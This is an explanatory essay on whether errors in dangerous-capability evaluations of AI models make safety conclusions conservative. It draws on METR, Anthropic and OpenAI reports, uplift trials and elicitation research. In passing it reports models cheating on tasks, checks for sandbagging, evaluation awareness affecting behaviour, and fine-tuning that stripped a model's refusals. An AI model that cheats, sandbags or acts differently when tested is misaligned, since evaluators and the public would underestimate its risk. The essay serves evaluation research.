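# When is it valid to argue that an AI evaluation's errors only make it conservative?

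## The argument and its five premises

Developers of advanced AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a power grid's computers or making a biological weapon. The people who run these tests often admit that the tests have flaws. Many add that the flaws exaggerate the danger, because the test was easier than real life or the model had seen some of the answers, so a model that still looked safe must be at least that safe. This is an a fortiori argument, which reasons that a conclusion that holds under less favourable assumptions holds all the more under the real ones. It relies on the errors being conservative, meaning that they make a stated safety conclusion harder to reach than it would be without them.

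In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the argument in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted to know whether this model, or OpenAI's models over the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep themselves running outside human control. Its main measure was the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on a suite of mostly software tasks. It then extended the trend in time horizons under aggressive assumptions to get an upper bound of 20 hours for the next six months, and judged even that too low for either danger.

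METR justified relying on a software benchmark by arguing that AI agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. Earlier agents could solve hour-long coding problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated its benchmark figures as "rough upper-bound estimates" of what the models could do in the world, and counted the mismatch between the benchmark and real settings as an error on the safe side.

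### Tests, thresholds and safety cases

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, typical targets are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The danger depends on the attacker as well as the model's skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a would-be attacker already has some of the expertise, money and equipment that the harm requires, and that evaluators should measure how much of the rest the model supplies. This contribution is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it.

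Interpreting a score requires a threshold, which is the level of measured capability at which a developer has said it will treat a model as dangerous. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, which the company has since replaced, a model sufficiently far below the thresholds could be released with the existing safeguards, while a model past a threshold needed stronger ones first. Concluding that a model is below a threshold is called ruling the capability out, and concluding that it has reached the threshold is called ruling the capability in. Anthropic explained in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview that it now puts less emphasis on the terms "rule-out" and "rule-in", because its newer policy requires an overall judgement of risk as well. It still draws such conclusions, and three months later it concluded that Claude Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for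 automating AI research.

Ruling in an ability is easier than ruling one out. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Cases* that a developer can prove a model has an ability by showing the model using it, whereas a model that fails may have the ability without having shown it. This is why arguments about the direction of errors appear mostly in rule-outs.

A rule-out is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In an AI safety case, the part about capability is the inability argument, which is the argument that the model could not cause the harm even if it or its user tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one as a set of capability red lines, with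 evidence that the system crosses none of them. Clymer and colleagues compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so it hardly matters whether the door is locked.

### The form of the argument

Stripped down, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- The score is below the threshold.
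- The errors make the score at least as high as the true level.
- So the true level is below the threshold.

If the true level is no higher than 45, and 45 is less than 60, then the true level is less than 60. The argument is deductively valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*). Any dispute therefore has to be about the premises.

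The premise that the score is below the threshold must hold for the generous score, which leaves the upward errors in. It held for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and counting them as successes raised the time horizon only to about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR (2026) made the same comparison for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. The higher figure was far outside the range that the tasks can measure, so it could not support the premise. METR called none of the figures robust and based its rule-out on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

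The premise about errors is more complicated. A score equals the true level plus the errors the assessors have listed plus any other errors, upward or downward. The score is at least as high as the true level only if all these errors add up to zero or more, and a list of upward errors accounts for only part of that total.

### The five premises

To base a decision about a model on a published score, a reader has to accept five premises: direction, completeness, transfer, independence and use.

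*Direction* is the premise that each listed error raises the score. Many limitations do not raise it, though assessors sometimes treat any admitted limitation as if it did. In its 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI names three effects that can distort a result. A model scores too high if it exploits a shortcut in the scoring or met the questions in training, but too low if it refuses to answer, because refusing hides what it can do.

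*Completeness* is the premise that no unlisted or opposite error, including chance, outweighs the listed ones. METR was unusually thorough in looking for ways it might have underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it found some. Seven tasks had faults that could make a capable model fail, and excluding them raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting cheating as success raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with a confidence interval that reached 17.4 hours. That upper bound is still under 20 hours for the model as it was tested, but it leaves less room for six months of growth than METR's main estimate did. METR also tried other software set-ups around the model, which seemed to do worse than its own, and searched 81 transcripts for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). It found none, but said it might have missed them.

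The completeness premise covers chance, because an unlucky sample of tasks lowers a score just as a bad prompt does. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. An upward bias of ten per cent gives no reassurance when the uncertainty is that large.

The omission critics suspect most often is the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better prompts, tools, training or effort. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that the companies leave such a gap and publish too little for outsiders to tell how large it is. The worry has some support from Anthropic, which disclosed in its Claude Mythos Preview report that late in its evaluations it had found oversights that put it at risk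 of underestimating its models, and that it was not confident it had found all such problems.

The premise of *transfer* is that a model that fails the test would also fail the real task. This allows a model to pass an easy test and still be harmless, but not to fail the test and still be able to do the real task. The test must therefore be no harder than reality in any respect that matters, which is difficult to arrange. CSIS notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. Tests leave out some obstacles the model would have faced, but also some aids, such as a helpful colleague or a second week to try again. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a version of this premise as one that safety cases often rely on.

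*Independence* means that the error does not begin to understate capability as models become more capable. Assessors often learn the direction of an error from earlier models and assume it holds for the new one. METR's view that benchmarks overstate AI agents' abilities came from experience with earlier agents, including a study in which experienced programmers gained little or nothing from early-2025 tools. That experience was reasonable evidence about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a modest step up from its predecessor, but it is weaker evidence about a model several steps further on. The error can change direction as models improve. For example, a judge (the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a success) may be lenient with a weak model's vague answers but mark down a strong model's correct answer because it goes beyond the answer key.

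The last premise, *use*, is that the developer would have acted on an alarming result. This premise concerns the developer's conduct rather than the model's true level, but it affects what a reader can learn from the result. If the developer would have responded to a score of 70 by raising the threshold or finding new reasons to discount the score, then "the score is below the threshold" would have come out true whatever the model did, and a reader learns nothing from it. The forum post criticizes OpenAI for not explaining which results on its tests for biological threats would have changed the company's mind. A threshold's wording can also matter a great deal. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading of "significant help" in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Claude Mythos Preview and many other models had already reached the threshold. It applied a stricter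 reading, under which the model had not, and expected to revise the text. Anthropic was open about this, and its reading may well be the sensible one, but a threshold is a weak check on a developer that settles the threshold's meaning alongside the result.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it reaches 60 points on a test, and the model scores 45. The assessors estimate that contamination, the model's prior exposure to test questions, answers or descriptions of the test, added 5 points. They mention this in their report and conclude that the model's true level is closer to 40. They do not mention, perhaps because they do not know, that poor prompts and tools lowered the score by 25 points. The true level is 45 − 5 + 25 = 65, which is over the threshold.

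Everything the assessors wrote about contamination is correct. The direction premise holds, but the completeness premise fails. Disclosing the contamination moved the reader's best guess from 45 to 40, further from the true value of 65.

The same sum shows how large a hidden error could have been without changing the conclusion. The score was 15 points under the threshold and contamination had inflated it by 5, so any unlisted downward error smaller than 20 points would have left the true level below 60. If poor elicitation had lowered the score by 15 points, the true level would have been 55. The claim that the score was at least as high as the truth would then have been false, but the model would still have been below the threshold. A broken premise therefore removes the proof that a model is safe without proving it dangerous. The distance between score and threshold is the evidence that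 remains.

### The argument in published safety cases

Clymer and colleagues set out a standard structure for inability arguments that contains most of the five premises. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how someone could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the plan. This is the transfer premise. The next steps are that the model fails the tasks even after extra training on them, and that such training reliably brings out what a model can do. This is a large part of the completeness premise. To make an evaluation more conservative, Clymer and colleagues propose showing a margin of safety, meaning that the model is far from the dangerous capability. They do not appeal to a list of errors that overstate what the model can do. They thought GPT-2, which is weak by present standards,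 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they found it difficult to rule out that modifications after release would make AI systems dangerous, so they asked developers to show a large margin.

The most detailed published version is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which covers the risk of cyberattacks. It was written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to the evidence. The researchers pick the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a high concern elsewhere. This is itself an a fortiori argument. One route is a technical non-expert using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The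 proxy tasks are hacking exercises in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string of text. The threshold is the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", and the evidence is that the model did not score above it.

To argue from that score back to their main claim, Goemans and colleagues need side-claims. One is that failure on the exercises means the route is of no concern (transfer). Another is that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model, which they split into insufficient effort by the evaluators and sandbagging by the model. A further side-claim is that these two cover all the key sources of under-elicitation. This is the completeness premise, or the main part of it, and Goemans and colleagues assume it without evidence. They acknowledge two defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in a safety case. Attackers may have improvements that evaluators never see, and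 a state may hold better training data. Their remedy for both is a sufficiently conservative threshold, in effect a wider gap between the score and the danger, but they do not say how wide. The apprentice threshold has also dated quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records models moving from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to their first expert-level ones in 2025.

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify the doubts about this template by having 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts and estimate how likely each defeater was to hold. The panel's estimates were 73 per cent for attackers having better data, 66 per cent for evaluators choosing tasks under commercial pressure, and 62 per cent for improvements that evaluators cannot see. Role-play by a small model is weak evidence for any of these figures, and Barrett and colleagues expect further work on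 a real safety case to mitigate or remove most of the defeaters. But all three defeaters would leave the score too low, and that is harder to dismiss than the figures.

Their arithmetic is more reliable than their panel. They found that in one fragment of the case, with seven components that must all be true, 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. By the same calculation, an argument that needs all five premises requires about 99 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall, if the doubts are unrelated. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) goes further and argues that behavioural tests alone cannot give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment needs.

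## One error, opposite effects on different conclusions

The five premises support only the conclusion that a model is below a threshold. Assessors also use the same tests to conclude that a model has reached a threshold, that it adds little to what people can already do, that it is no more capable than an earlier model, or that it behaves well. Whether an error is conservative depends on the conclusion, because an error that is conservative for one can make another too easy to reach.

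The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report Anthropic published with the model in September 2026, shows how the same error can strengthen one conclusion and weaken another. For many of its tests on biological and chemical weapons, the company used a version of the model without the usual safeguards, but even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic's lower threshold is significantly helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and its higher threshold is standing in for the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tests, against a mark of 0.80, and the company treats it as having reached the lower threshold. Refusals strengthen that finding, since without them the scores would have been at least as high. But the company also concluded that the model is below the higher threshold, relying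 partly on experts who had worked with a version without the usual safeguards, and refusals weaken that conclusion. Anthropic judged the effect too small to matter, which may well be right.

### Four errors and five conclusions

The table shows whether an error makes the conclusion in each column heading easier or harder to reach than it would be without the error. For a reassuring conclusion, "harder" means the error is conservative.

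| Error | Rule-out: model is below the threshold | Rule-in: model has reached it | Uplift is small | New model is no more capable than the old | Model behaves well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Easier | Harder | Easier | Depends which model it holds back more | Usually easier |
| Contamination | Harder | Easier | Depends what the control group could find | Depends which model saw more | Usually easier |
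| Lenient judge | Harder | Easier | Usually easier | Usually easier | Easier |
| Simplified environment | Usually harder | Usually easier | Depends which steps are missing | Depends which steps are missing | Usually easier |

The first two columns show opposite effects because ruling a capability out requires a low score and ruling it in requires a high one. Weak elicitation strengthens a finding that a capability is present, because a model that broke into a computer with poor tools could also do it with better ones. It weakens a finding that the capability is absent, because the model may have failed only because of the tools. The other three errors raise the score, so they have the reverse effects. If a model had already seen the answers, its success may only reflect memorization, but its failure is stronger evidence than usual that it lacks the capability.

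An error's effect on measured uplift depends on whether it affects people with the model more than people without it. Weak elicitation can only hold back people who have the model, so it lowers measured uplift. Contamination raises it if the answer is available only through the model, but the control group may be able to find a published answer with a web search. A simplified environment may lower measured uplift by leaving out the steps on which the model would have helped most, or raise it by leaving out steps on which the model would have been useless.

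Developers base some rule-outs on comparisons between models. Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Claude Opus 5, and no trials with human participants, because it judged that the model did not go beyond Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 notes that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. An error common to both models cancels out of such a comparison only if it moves both scores by the same amount.

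Leaving something out of a test may bias a comparison between two models in either direction. On the automated tests, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat the older Mythos 5. Anthropic then gave each model a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One attempt by Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs, and another delivered nothing and went silent for its last eight hours. Three runs are not many, but they suggest that the shorter tests had left out something Opus 5 was worse at. If Mythos 5 had had the hidden weakness instead, the same omission would have exaggerated its ability and concealed progress.

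An error can also change one conclusion without affecting another. In an older version of a virology question test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. All four scores are far above the experts' average of 0.221, so the update did not affect whether either model had matched the experts. It did reverse the models' ranking, though Anthropic sensibly treats differences of this size as unimportant.

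A test that is too easy can likewise fail to support one conclusion and still support another. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR could still report that Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and that the results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend.

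In the last column, all four errors tend to favour the reassuring conclusion. A behaviour test gives a model opportunities to do something wrong, such as lying or sabotage, and counts how often it does. A poorly equipped model may lack the means to misbehave. A model that has read about the test may recognise it and act accordingly, a lenient judge excuses bad conduct, and a simplified environment may offer little reason to misbehave. The last three errors are usually conservative for a rule-out, but usually not when the question is whether the model behaves well. The size of the effect is often unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on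 the model's behaviour.

### How a lenient judge hides uplift

Suppose 10 per cent of people succeed at a dangerous task without a model and 40 per cent succeed with it. The true uplift is 30 percentage points, and the developer's threshold is 25. The judge is lenient and passes a third of failed attempts.

- Without the model, 90 per cent fail. The judge passes a third of them, which adds 30 points, and reports a success rate of 40 per cent.
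- With the model, 60 per cent fail. The judge passes a third of them, which adds 20 points, and reports a success rate of 60 per cent.

The reported uplift is 20 points, which is under the threshold. The judge's leniency inflated both success rates but made the model look less dangerous, because the group without the model had more failures that could be wrongly passed. An assessor who concluded that a lenient judge must have overstated the risk would be right about each rate but wrong about the uplift. The distortion is larger if the developer reports a ratio, because the model made success four times as likely and the reported rates suggest only one and a half times.

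The same judge would be conservative for a different conclusion. If the developer's threshold were a 50 per cent success rate among people using the model, the reported 60 per cent would raise a false alarm, since the true figure is 40. A stricter judge would not necessarily measure the uplift more accurately. If it passed no failures but rejected a third of real successes, it would report about 7 and 27 per cent, and the uplift would again be 20 points.

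### A laboratory trial with novices

This problem directly affects biological uplift studies, because their main result is a difference between groups. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the largest public trial of this kind between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

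The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the models completed all three (5.2 per cent), against five without (6.6 per cent). But in cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the control group, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

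Much of the trial's design made it easier to conclude that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little uplift. There was a floor effect in the core tasks, which so few people finished that a difference had little room to appear. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Cell culture was closer to having a ceiling effect, because over half of the control group succeeded. Even if everyone with a model had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.8 times the control group's.

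The control group had search engines, textbooks and videos, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Good alternatives lower the measured uplift. This isn't an error if the study is meant to measure what AI adds to the internet, but it would be if the result were used to estimate how much AI helps someone working from a textbook. But the researchers did not let participants post questions on forums or write to anyone for help. A real novice could do both, so these rules may have made the control group too weak and the measured uplift too large.

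Participants' inexperience with the models probably lowered the uplift. They had four hours of general training, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. The evidence is mixed, since people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. But a determined attacker could practise for longer than these participants did. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 reflects chance variation and does not account for what better users would have achieved. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

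The trial's simplifications are conservative for one of its conclusions but not necessarily for another. Participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues also loosened the criterion for virus production after the trial ended, before they knew who had been in which group. These simplifications are conservative for the conclusion that few novices with a model could complete the real work. They don't establish whether the measured uplift is too high or too low, because an easier task can help either group more. Moving the work onto a computer is a more drastic simplification. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written, multiple-choice and programming tasks. Such tasks leave out manual skill, which people may learn better from a video than from a chatbot, so a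 large uplift on them may not carry over to a laboratory.

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. The organiser still considers the result informative, rightly, because most of the experts and forecasters had expected a much larger effect. But errors in measured uplift affect estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the repeat understated a true fivefold uplift, their estimate of that likelihood would be lower.

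### An exercise with experts

Anthropic reported a different kind of study in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. The task was a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No pair worked without AI, so the study has no control group to check this estimate against.

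Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could replace scarce specialists, so the alarming result was a *small* gap between the two kinds of pair. In the novice trial, it would have been a large gap between the groups. If the graders could not distinguish good plans from excellent ones, or if the model wrote most of every plan, generalists and specialists would score alike regardless of how useful their own knowledge was. This ceiling effect would make the model look more dangerous, so it is conservative for the conclusion that the model cannot replace specialists. In the novice trial, a ceiling effect made the model look safer.

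The comparison group had the opposite effect. The specialists also had the model, which presumably made them harder to match than specialists working alone, who are the people the model would have to replace. A narrow win for the specialists would therefore have been weak reassurance. The generalists won two of their three places outright, which is more striking because the specialists had the same help.

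Inexperience mattered less than in the novice trial because every biologist was paired with an expert user, but it still mattered. A month later, Anthropic wrote that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone even for researchers with long experience of using models. Any help the pairs failed to get would make the model look less able to replace a specialist, particularly if generalists did not know what to ask.

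Anthropic called the exercise the strongest sign from any single evaluation that Mythos 5 might have reached the higher threshold. It still concluded that the model had not, citing weak open-ended ideas and poor recovery from errors in its other tests. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Six pairs are too few to settle the question. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart.

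### Progress that looks slower than it is

A trend is a comparison between models, so errors in the older scores matter as much as errors in the newer ones. Suppose an old model's true level is 30 but it scores 45 on a test, while a new model's true level is 50 and it scores 55. Both scores are too high, so each is conservative when used to rule out that its own model has reached a threshold. But true progress was 20 points and measured progress was 10. Someone who expects the next model to improve by the same amount will predict 65 from the test scores, but would predict 70 from the true levels. If the threshold is 70, the forecast from the test scores is not conservative, even though both scores were too high.

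METR's six-month forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was vulnerable to this error. Inflated scores for old models would have made the trend look flatter, and only METR's aggressive assumptions could have offset this.

Uneven conditions can have the same effect in trials with people. In a trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. People using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, people using the later Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Everyone had 16 hours of working time, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread it over four days and the others over three. If the extra day helped, it lowered the Opus 4.5 group's failure count and made the improvement since that model look smaller. With only 10 to 12 people using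 each model, chance could also explain much of the pattern. Neither problem changes the rule-out, because the company's threshold for notable performance was below 1.8 failures and no group came close to it.

Later exercises are even harder to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November system card, in which graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The later exercise used different tasks, so the drop from 72.5 days for Mythos 5 need not mean that the newer model helped less. Even the rise from 8.4 to 15 is uncertain, because the Mythos 5.2 teams reported significant trouble with the software around the model. If the Opus 5.5 teams had less trouble, those figures understate the newer model's advantage.

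## Elicitation gaps and what a failed test can rule out

A model can fail a test of an ability it has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to the prompts it received, and possesses it if it would respond well to some reasonable prompt, even if nobody has found that prompt. A prompt that supplies the ability itself, such as a French dictionary in a test of French vocabulary, does not count.

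A test measures only the capability a model exhibits, so the score is a lower bound on the capability it has. Ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. Evaluators who treat a low score as ruling out a capability are therefore assuming that the elicitation gap, the difference between what the model exhibits and what it can do, is small.

### Where the gap comes from

Refusals are the most obvious cause. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, a model it released in August 2025, on long-form questions about biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training, to comply and to do better at biology, raised the score above the human experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. The original zero did not show that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

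The effects of prompts are harder to predict. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden abilities in several models using sensible prompts as well as Bible verses and even instructions to do badly. Some of the unrelated prompts raised scores, and different models responded to different ones. Evaluators who have tried a dozen prompts therefore cannot tell how a model would have scored with another.

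Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and check its work. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give an example of its effect in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On one cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the software flaws of a common type. With better scaffolding built by another team, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

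Evaluators also limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may read and write on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budget on five benchmarks, and added AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. On several benchmarks, including one of advanced mathematics, the models kept improving well past the usual budget. About 8 per cent of AISI's shorter cyber tasks went unsolved until the budget reached 10 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. No model finished a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

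Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter for ruling out a capability. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to about 14. (AISI used the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is stricter than the usual 50 per cent.) Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. This breaks the independence premise, because a fixed limit can hide much of what this year's models can do even if it hardly affected last year's.

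More tokens do not always help. On a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget barely raised one model's success rate on hacking problems. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code it has written. Evaluators can check whether more tokens would help by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the budget was too small. A flat curve suggests that the budget was large enough, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on steps can also flatten it.

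Allowing only one attempt per task understates what a persistent user could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit repeatedly raised performance on every benchmark where they tried it. Testing a model without fine-tuning it (training it further on a particular kind of task) also understates what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker with a copy of the model can fine-tune it even if the evaluators did not.

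### The dispute over upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability while they rely on observed behaviour. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's full capability, and new scaffolding or further training may turn a failure into a success. It is also unsafe to infer from failures on each part of a task that a model cannot do the whole, because a model that narrowly fails each part might learn what it lacks from material that a user puts in the prompt.

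Barnett and Thiergart are less absolute about misuse. A person can only misuse the abilities that someone manages to get out of the model, so evaluators who are better at eliciting them than any attacker could in principle set a useful upper limit on what attackers could do. They could use models without safety training, or fine-tune a model for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, but in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations fell short. They add that evaluators lose this advantage if attackers steal the model. They see no such remedy for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator found.

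Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes giving evaluators an advantage by using a "bounding adversary", a team of testers at least as dangerous as the people a developer is worried about. A hundred full-time contractors would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. If outsiders published better methods, the contractors could use them too. The developer then has to judge whether the team has enough labour and skill, which is easier than judging whether any possible prompt would work.

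This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it supports a narrower claim than "the model cannot do it".

The narrower claim is that certain people will not get the model to do the task within a certain period. That claim holds a fortiori only if the evaluators' advantage on the day of the test exceeds everything that users will later gain from better methods and more effort, for as long as they have the model.

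Suppose evaluators can get a model to score 50 points, users can get it to score only 35 at release, and the threshold is 60. If better methods add 5 points a year, users match the evaluators' score after three years and reach the threshold after five. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test every few months and respond to the results, as Redwood Research recommends. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, so its testers would have to get as much out of the model as anyone ever will, and Redwood Research doubts that any team could.

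### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI faced this problem with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, modify and run. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, suitable training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

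The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. One round brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and a mixture of public and specially made data, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 hacking exercises. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

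The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version hardly improved, and scored below o3 on every test that could distinguish the models. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach. Other methods, including supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of successful work), added at most four percentage points.

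OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning method but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

The study is much better evidence than a test of the released model would have been, but it doesn't establish a strict upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their scaffolding was simple, and that restoring the biological documents OpenAI had removed from the original training data might have helped. Each limitation would make the true worst case higher than the measured one. They had some evidence against the last concern, since o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction in biological data, did about equally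 well on biology.

Any elicitation gap in the tests that had placed o3 below High also affects the comparison with o3. And o3 may not have been far below High, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b would add little to the dangers of existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b but not the rival models, which gave it an advantage, so a rival that matched it was probably at least as capable. The unequal treatment is therefore conservative for OpenAI's conclusion, but not for a conclusion about how dangerous open-weight models are in general, because it understates what the rivals could do after fine-tuning.

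A year later, open-weight models were much more capable. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that they matched the cyber performance of the best closed models from four months earlier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the evaluation's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

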